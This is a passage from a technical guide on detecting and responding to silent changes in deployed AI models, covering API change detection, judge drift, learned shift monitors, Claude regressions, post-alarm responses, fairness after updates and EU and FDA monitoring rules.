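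They then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of the changes affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be more stable. No provider has confirmed any of the changes. Two providers did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and two declined to give details. The alarm rule required $S$ to exceed 1.0 and to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. These limits are strict, but the rule's ARL is unknown.

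Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the model's answers. It sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The model then picks its most likely token, so most prompts always produce the same first token. But for some prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny numerical variations decide which one appears. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so that the same token appears every time.

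To find border inputs, B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. It records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline, then collects three answers to each at every later check. Three answers to a single prompt are too few to rely on, because an unchanged model gives three matching answers 25% of the time if both tokens are equally likely. It does this for all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks, so combining prompts makes the method usable.

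B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for \$2.20 a year with hourly checks, while the best earlier method that used only answers needed \$67 to reach 0.88. Depending on the search, 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one border input. In a separate trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters on 29 January 2026.

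Eight changes in 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the difference may not mean that changes have become more frequent.

### Why a detected change may be harmless

Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, a change that would probably make no difference to patients. It cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, which converts text to tokens.

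A large change can also be an improvement. In the translation test, Aya scored 0.30 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, while Llama 3 scored 0.17. The alarm correctly signalled a change, but a hospital that responded by switching back to Llama 3 would have made its translations worse.

Any change matters to a scientist who needs to reproduce an experiment. The hospital cares about particular behaviours, so it should treat an alarm from one of these cheap methods as a reason to run a more expensive test of those behaviours. The cheap checks cost little enough to run every hour, and the hospital pays for the full test only when they detect a change.

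The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because a provider could make answers shorter at busy times without affecting the first token. The Claude Code changes of spring 2026 affected the product but not the API, so neither method would have detected them by querying the API. The hospital could likewise break its assistant by editing its instructions, so it should also send some test prompts through the complete assistant.

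### When the judge changes

A judge is usually also a rented model, so its provider may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether the judge or the system it scores has changed. Before monitoring begins, the operator sets aside some human-graded answers, called anchors. The current judge then re-scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. Changes to the system cannot affect these old answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human grades shifts, the judge must have changed.

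The method runs two kinds of e-process at once, one of which tests for a drop in the quality of live answers. A cheap judge scores every answer, a stronger judge scores a random 30%, and the monitor tracks each topic and criterion separately. In a test where quality fell slightly in only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop.

The other e-process bets on the anchors. Let $y_i$ be the judge's score for an anchor and $h_i$ the human grade, both between 0 and 1. The gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

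$$g_i = \frac{y_i - h_i + 1}{2},$$

and each anchor multiplies the bettor's wealth by $1 + \lambda_i(q_0 - g_i)$. Here $q_0$ is the original judge's average gap and $\lambda_i$ is a non-negative stake that depends only on earlier anchors. This bet wins if the judge becomes stricter, and a second bet with the sign reversed wins if it becomes more lenient. The judge does not have to agree with people. If it has always been too generous by 0.1, that is already part of $q_0$.

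A stricter judge also lowers the scores of live answers, so the quality monitor may raise an alarm before the anchors do. After a quality alarm, Li's rule therefore waits for a set number of items, called the guard window. The rule attributes the change to the judge if the anchors raise an alarm first or within the window, and to the system if the window ends without an anchor alarm.

Li tested the rule on a dataset of assistants' answers and a dataset of summaries. Each run had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300, and the judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. In one test, a stricter prompt lowered the judge's scores by up to 0.15 on the answers and 0.23 on the summaries. With a guard window of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 10 of 60 runs on the answers and 3 of 60 on the summaries. With a window of 300, it did so in 3 runs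 on the answers and none on the summaries.

With too few anchors, the rule can wrongly attribute a change in the judge to the system. With 50 anchors, one re-scoring every 20 items, a guard window of 50 and an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores, it made this error in 48 of 60 runs on the answers and 58 of 60 on the summaries. Li advises using enough anchors to detect a judge change before it can trigger the quality monitor, then widening the guard window to catch most of the remaining cases.

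Li also compared the anchor e-process with two older methods on a subtler change, in which Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The first repeats a rolling-window z-test at the 5% level after every new anchor score. The second is a Page–Hinkley chart, a close relative of the CUSUM, with a threshold set on 60 unchanged streams to limit false alarms to 10%. Each cell gives the result for answers, then summaries.

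| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Detected the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley chart | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% |
| Anchor e-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% |

The z-test's detection rates mean little, since it raised alarms about as often when nothing had changed. The engineer's daily significance test failed in the same way. The Page–Hinkley chart stayed within its false-alarm limit, but on the answers it was no more likely to raise an alarm after the judge changed than when nothing changed. A chart set up to detect a smaller change might have done better.

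The comparison also favoured the e-process, because the change came after only 60 anchor scores. An e-detector would be a better choice for a monitor that runs for years.

Li's false-alarm guarantee also assumes that $q_0$ is exact, but a real model judge's scores for the same anchor vary between identical requests. If repeated scores for an anchor have a standard deviation of 0.1, a baseline computed from one score for each of 200 anchors has a standard error of about 0.007. This is small compared with the changes Li tested, but it could cause a false alarm in a monitor that runs long enough. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce the error.

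If both the judge and the system change, the rule is designed to flag the judge, because scores from a changed judge are not reliable evidence about the system. When the rule flags the judge, the system may therefore have changed too. A more lenient judge is especially risky because its higher scores can hide a fall in quality. The anchors can also go out of date if people's idea of a good answer changes. Because the method pools all anchors, it may miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic.

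With 200 anchors and the stronger judge scoring 30% of live answers, the method costs about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score every answer. Another version cuts this to 21% but misses most real falls in quality.

### Monitors that learn what to look for

All these scores require someone to decide in advance what might go wrong. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor work this out as texts arrive. At each step, it estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier $f_t$ to distinguish earlier texts from later ones. It then bets that the next text, $X_t$, will look more like the later ones than a typical text from before the change. The running total is

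$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})\left(1 + \lambda_t\left[f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m f_t(Z_i)\right]\right),$$

where $Z_1, \ldots, Z_m$ are calibration texts from a period without a change. The monitor must not use these texts to train the classifier, or the comparison would be biased.

This has the form of the sum e-detector, but it uses the average over the calibration texts in place of an exact expected value. The ARL guarantee therefore holds only in the limit as $m$ grows. Zhou and colleagues found that 30 texts were enough to control false alarms in their experiments, but a monitor with a much longer ARL would probably need more texts. If half of all texts mention some topic, an estimate of that share from 30 texts has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the same error affects every bet on that topic.

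One version of the monitor looks for changes in embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Another uses yes-or-no questions about the texts, which a language model proposes. When the researchers raised the share of reviews mentioning ambience in a stream of restaurant reviews from 52% to 88%, the version with questions detected the change faster than any other practical method. It arrived at the question of whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. It was slightly slower than a monitor that was given the average difference between the two sets of reviews in advance.

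They also tested the monitors on clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts notes and doctors edit them. The notes came from the 60 days before and after a known update to the rheumatology department's scribe. The version with embeddings detected the change faster, probably because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes. But the questions were more useful for understanding what had happened. Doctors were making fewer edits to reorganise notes or remove unnecessary text. Many rheumatologists also said that the notes had improved, so this was another correct alarm about a beneficial change.

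Zhou and colleagues caution that a question may detect something that only accompanies the real cause, so an expert still has to interpret the result. Their theory also assumes that texts are independent, but messages from the same conversation are not.

### Regressions that Anthropic's evaluations missed

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, and that the decline first looked like normal variation. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company admitting that its evaluations did not capture the degradation. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to the B3IT paper by Chauvin and colleagues. If the success rate on affected requests had dropped by 20 percentage points, the overall rate would have fallen by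 only 3.2 points.

A similar failure followed in 2026, when three changes to Claude Code led to six weeks of complaints, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic published its own account of what its checks showed for each change.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | What Anthropic's checks showed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence, but much faster answers |
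| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | No fault in code reviews, automated tests or internal use |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | No regression in weeks of testing, then a 3% drop in a broader evaluation |

The evaluations did detect the effect of the first change, but Anthropic had effectively set its tolerance for lost quality too high. It accepted a small loss in return for speed, then reversed the decision when users disagreed.

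The second change introduced a bug that the tests did not cover. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so more runs of the same tests would not have caught it. An unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most of Anthropic's own sessions.

The third change shows that a small drop is hard to detect even with the right tasks. Suppose the 3% was a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67%. With 500 separate tasks for each version, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, about as large as the drop. Detecting the drop 80% of the time would take about 3,700 tasks per version, though running the same tasks on both versions could reduce that number.

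Anthropic eventually found the faults through users' reports, which were hard to distinguish from normal variation at first. Each change also affected different users at different times, so the overall pattern looked inconsistent. Separate charts for each model and software version might have made the pattern clearer.

Anthropic has since said that it will run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and gradually release any change that could reduce quality. A gradual release also helps with monitoring if the company chooses at random which users get the change first. The other users then provide a baseline for the same days, so a shift in what people ask affects both groups equally, and a betting test can compare the two groups' scores directly.

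## What to do after an alarm

If the hospital's CUSUM raises an alarm about the model's true positive rate, the alarm is probably false, because the lowest-cost threshold gives about 14 false alarms for every real one. Even a real alarm does not identify the cause. Staff therefore need a routine that starts with quick checks and leaves expensive steps such as retraining for later.

### Finding the cause

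The first step is to check the data pipeline, because retraining on corrupted data builds the fault into the model. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic check that compares recent inputs with a clean early period. It looks for extra missing values, values that have stopped changing, and means or variances more than three standard deviations from normal. It also measures the typical jump from one value to the next, which can reveal scrambled inputs even when their average looks normal.

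On one stream, this check caught 99.9% of crudely corrupted inputs and flagged no clean ones. It caught only 0.5% of inputs with a subtler fault, designed to evade it, in which some values switched units and a few went missing. That fault still raised the model's error rate by 4.1 percentage points, so staff should also compare some raw patient records with the inputs the model received. They should check the labels too and, for a language model, whether the judge has changed.

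The CUSUM estimates that the change began just after its total was last at zero. For a fall from 80% to 70%, this estimate is usually right to within about a day. Staff can then look for a software release, a new clinic or a change of policy around that date. A match is only a clue, because a false alarm also has a starting date, and in a busy hospital something will have happened near it.

The estimated start of the change also affects the measured fall in performance. If the "before" period includes cases from after the change, the fall looks too small. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore end that period 200 observations before the estimated start. After an abrupt change, this gap cut the error in the "before" accuracy from 8.1 points to 0.3. After a gradual change that the detector had dated almost exactly, the gap excluded good data and increased the error from 0.4 points to 3.7.

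Next, staff can split the cases since that date by group, clinic and type of input. Suppose one clinic supplies 20 of the 100 patients a day who need care. If the fault affects only that clinic, its true positive rate must have fallen to 30% to lower the hospital's rate to 70%, so a single day's cases would show about 6 hits there instead of 16. Staff should confirm the result on new cases, because a search through many subgroups can turn up differences by chance.

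### Choosing a response

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| No fault after a full check | Restart the monitor with the same baseline |
| A temporary change that the model handles well | Wait and keep monitoring |
| A broken data feed | Repair the feed |
| A faulty new version of the model or its software | Roll back to the previous version |
| A lasting change in how inputs relate to outcomes | Retrain once there are enough new labels |
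| Serious harm and no quick remedy | Withdraw the model |

Rolling back to the old version is fast, but it helps only if that version still works. If patients' illnesses have changed, the old model will probably do no better than the current one. Sadeghian and colleagues also warn that an automatic rollback can silently restore a model that was replaced for known faults.

Retraining is slow when labels arrive late. With Sadeghian and colleagues' default settings, the operator waits for labels on 1,890 cases from after the change before retraining. With 333 patients a day and a 30-day label delay, the hospital could retrain about 36 days after the change began. By then the model would have missed about 360 extra patients. In the meantime, the hospital could lower the model's cut-off to flag more patients, but this would also produce more false positives.

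A retrained model may also be worse than the one it replaces, so many companies first try it on a small share of traffic (canary deployment). Sadeghian and colleagues give the new model a fifth of the cases, then all of them, with the old model on standby. Each stage has to wait for its own labels. In the hospital, the whole process would take about 102 days from the start of the change, so it would suit only changes many months apart.

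Withdrawing the model makes sense when patients would do better without it. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, cite a sepsis model that staff temporarily disabled after it produced 43% more alerts early in the coronavirus pandemic. It is less clear when a fairness gap alone justifies withdrawing a model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) lists this among the questions researchers and policymakers still have to answer.

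The hospital should decide in advance who can take these steps. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports similar advice from Marcus Schabacker, head of the health care safety nonprofit ECRI. The article distinguishes between the authority to override a single result, to suspend a system across a unit, and to bring it back into use. It suggests testing the arrangements with drills.

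### Retraining, alerting and rolling back compared

Sadeghian and colleagues tested whether choosing carefully between responses works better than retraining at every alarm. When a detector raises an alarm, their method retrains the model if enough labels have arrived and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise, it alerts a person. It tries out each retrained model as described above, and rolls back if the new model does worse or the inputs look corrupted.

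They compared it with simpler policies on 13 data streams, including electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensors. Five contained artificial changes. A policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its actions. The penalty for an alert was 5% of the penalty for retraining, and the penalty for a rollback was 20%.

The researchers had specified six hypotheses in advance, and the results did not fully support any of them.

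| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The full method beats every simpler policy on most streams | When retraining cost as much as one error, it beat all the serious alternatives on none of the 13 streams |
| Rollback limits the damage from corrupted data | On about 539,000 predictions, the method scored about 26,000 lower than retraining at every alarm |
| Alerts prevent needless retraining at no cost to the score | The method retrained less often before the artificial change on all five test streams, but scored lower on four |
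| Abrupt changes lead to more retraining, gradual ones to more rollbacks and recurring ones to more alerts | Abrupt changes led to the least retraining, and only the prediction about alerts held, by a small margin |
| Trying out new models reduces the harm from bad ones | The planned test did not run, but removing the trial stage raised the score on 11 of 13 streams |
| After corrupted data, separate rules for different kinds of rollback speed up recovery from a real change | There was no difference on the planned stream, but a clear advantage on one built afterwards to show the effect |

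The trial stage did badly because it rejected many new models that would have improved the score. The method also had less training data than competing methods because it required labels from after the change. This especially hurt its performance when the inputs were corrupted, since the relation between true inputs and outcomes had not changed and older data would still have been useful.

Caution about retraining helped when retraining was expensive. On each of four streams, the full method beat all three alternatives (retraining at every alarm, retraining on a schedule and doing nothing), but only when the cost of retraining fell within a certain range. The lower end of that range varied by stream, from 41 to 237 errors per retraining. If an error means a missed patient and costs \$20,000, as in the hospital, retraining would have to cost more than \$820,000 to reach even the lowest range.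 Below that price, these results favour retraining readily.

However, a score based on average accuracy doesn't account for the concentrated harm a bad model can do in a hospital, or for the clinical approval that every new version may need. The evidence is also narrow, since 12 of the 13 streams come from five datasets. A repeat on five streams with a different type of model turned one of the method's wins over retraining at every alarm into a loss.

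### Restarting the monitor

Each version of the model needs its own baseline. If the hospital rolls back to a version that flags 78% of patients who need care, a chart still set for 80% would raise a false alarm about every 15 days instead of every 51. After an update that improves the model, the old baseline can hide a real fall in that percentage. The hospital also has to reset the running total to zero, because it contains evidence about a model no longer in use.

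Sadeghian and colleagues switch their detector off for a short time after each update and then give it a new baseline. In the hospital, collecting 1,000 baseline cases would take 10 days and confirming the last of them another 30, so the new model would run for 40 days without an alarm. The hospital can shorten this gap by running the new model on recent labelled cases that were not used to train it, which gives a provisional baseline to use until live results arrive.

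The ARL describes only the wait from the monitor's start to its first alarm. If staff investigate a false alarm and leave the total at the threshold, the next miss will raise another. If they reset the total to zero, the average wait is again 5,140 cases, provided the new cases follow the baseline independently of the old ones. When misses come in clusters, a false alarm often comes in the middle of one. The rest of the cluster then counts toward the new total, so the next false alarm tends to come sooner.

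Restarting also weakens a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. If the hospital updates its model every month and gives each new monitor a 5% limit, the risks accumulate as they do with daily significance tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year can reach 46%. To keep the total at 5%, the hospital can give the $k$-th monitor a limit of $0.05/(k(k+1))$. For a betting test, this raises the twelfth monitor's threshold from 20 to 3,120 and adds about 179 cases to the delay in detecting a fall to 70%.

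Frequent resets can also hide a slow decline. Suppose the true positive rate falls by half a point a month, and the hospital updates the baseline each month. The rate then never falls more than half a point below the current baseline. Over 20 months, it would drop from 80% to 70%, the change the hospital wanted to detect, but the hospital would get about 14 alarms, compared with about 12 if nothing had changed.

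The remedy is to run a second chart whose baseline stays at the original 80% through every update. That chart would raise an alarm about every 15 days once the rate reached 78%, and about every four days once it reached 75%. For fairness, the second chart would measure the gap against a fixed tolerance, like the one in Narla's monitor, so that an unacceptable gap could not come to count as normal after an update. The hospital should change the fixed baseline or tolerance only by an explicit decision, and should record the reasons.

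### What updates do to fairness

An update that restores a model's overall performance may not restore it for every group. Davis and colleagues studied this with records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then followed the models from 2014 to 2023, with and without automatic updates.

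A detector monitored calibration across all patients, and after each alarm the system either kept the model as it was or recalibrated its scores. It recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Recalibration gives the same correction to every patient with the same score, so it cannot repair an error that affects only one group.

The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but it fell more for Black patients. Updates improved accuracy for both groups without closing the resulting gap. Without updates, the gap in accuracy between men and women widened for all three outcomes. Updates brought it back to about its original size for readmission, partly reversed the widening for mortality and had no clear effect for pneumonia.

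Some gaps narrowed because the model got worse for one group. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, so the two groups became more alike. Updates improved calibration more for men than for women, which left a larger gap in later years. Men made up 91% of the patients, so an update based on everyone's data mostly reflects how the model performs for men.

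Whether an update helped also depended on the metric. The readmission model's true positive rate rose over the years without updates, but recalibration lowered it below its starting level, even as accuracy and calibration improved. A hospital that cares most about missed patients could have made its model worse by responding to a calibration alarm. The study was exploratory and did not correct for its many comparisons, so the individual trends are less certain than the general finding that updates can improve or worsen fairness.

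### Checking whether an update reduced a gap

After an update, the hospital may want to show that the gap between groups is smaller than it would have been with the old model. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, examined when such a claim is reliable. In their design, the old and updated models score the same newly labelled cases, which nobody has used for training or for deciding on updates. If $g_{\text{new},t}$ and $g_{\text{old},t}$ are the two models' gaps in period $t$, the average change over $n$ periods is

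$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(|g_{\text{new},t}| - |g_{\text{old},t}|\big).$$

A negative $D$ means that updating reduced the gap. The difficulty comes from the absolute values. Even if a model has no real gap, a sample will show a small one by chance in one direction or the other, and the absolute value makes both positive.

Ceross and Zhu give an example in which the old model has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups and the update raises one group's rate to 55%, so the gap grows by 5 points. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, chance gives the old model an average apparent gap of about 2 points but hardly affects the new model's average gap. The estimated increase therefore averages only 3 points. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate less variable but leaves this bias unchanged, so a narrower error margin can give false confidence.

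They also compared two common ways of computing a 95% interval from resampled data. In 2,000 simulated audits, both methods used the same data and gave intervals of the same width. An audit counted as conclusive if its interval showed a reduction, an increase or a change within half a point of zero.

| Method | Intervals containing the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
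| Percentile | 92.2% | 78 | 3 |
| Basic | 84.6% | 376 | 43 |

The basic method reached a conclusion five times as often as the percentile method, but about 10% of its conclusions were wrong, compared with about 4% for the percentile method. In 13 cases it indicated a reduction that had not happened. An organisation that tried both and reported the basic method's result because it reached more conclusions would be relying on the less reliable method.

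If the hospital knows which group has the lower rate, it can avoid this bias by comparing signed gaps rather than absolute ones. It should also report each group's rate, as Ceross and Zhu recommend, since a gap can narrow for bad reasons.

An outside auditor has a harder task if the owner keeps changing the model during the audit. Narla, Ajarra and Basu (2026) worked out how many labelled samples an auditor needs to check for equal selection rates in this situation, and which updates leave the selection-rate gap unchanged. For example, an updated model might flag different patients but the same number in each group. An earlier audit of selection rates would still be valid, but the true positive rates could have changed completely. An owner who knew which metric the auditor would check could keep that metric steady while others got worse.

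### What regulators require

Neither the EU's AI rules nor US practice for medical devices sets a limit on false alarms or detection delay. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up a monitoring system proportionate to the risks. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. Ceross and Zhu point out that the Act's monitoring and risk management provisions also cover risks to fundamental rights, so an unfair model can be a compliance problem even if its average accuracy is steady.

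The provider must have a monitoring plan, but Article 72 does not specify how large a change the plan must detect or how quickly. A monitor with an ARL of a week and one with an ARL of ten years could both fit its wording. Article 73 sets a deadline for reporting serious incidents, normally 15 days, but that period starts only when someone becomes aware of the incident, so the deadline does not limit how long a fault can go undetected.

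These duties are not yet in force for most companies. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

US regulators are still deciding how to measure the performance of medical AI after its release. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comment on this after an advisory committee discussed it in November 2024. Medical Device Network reported that many devices on the US market had been tested mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes a research programme on detecting changes in a device's inputs, monitoring its outputs and finding the causes of performance changes. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize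 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year.

ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of US hospitals will take part and 12 months of data will feed public dashboards and independent evaluations. More than 1,600 authorised devices are on the market. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so the dashboards are probably more than a year away.

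ECRI has also extended its network for reporting medical device problems to AI, according to Health Data Management. Such a network can collect faults that staff notice in individual cases, but a fall in the true positive rate from 80% to 70% is hard to notice that way because each missed patient looks like the earlier misses.
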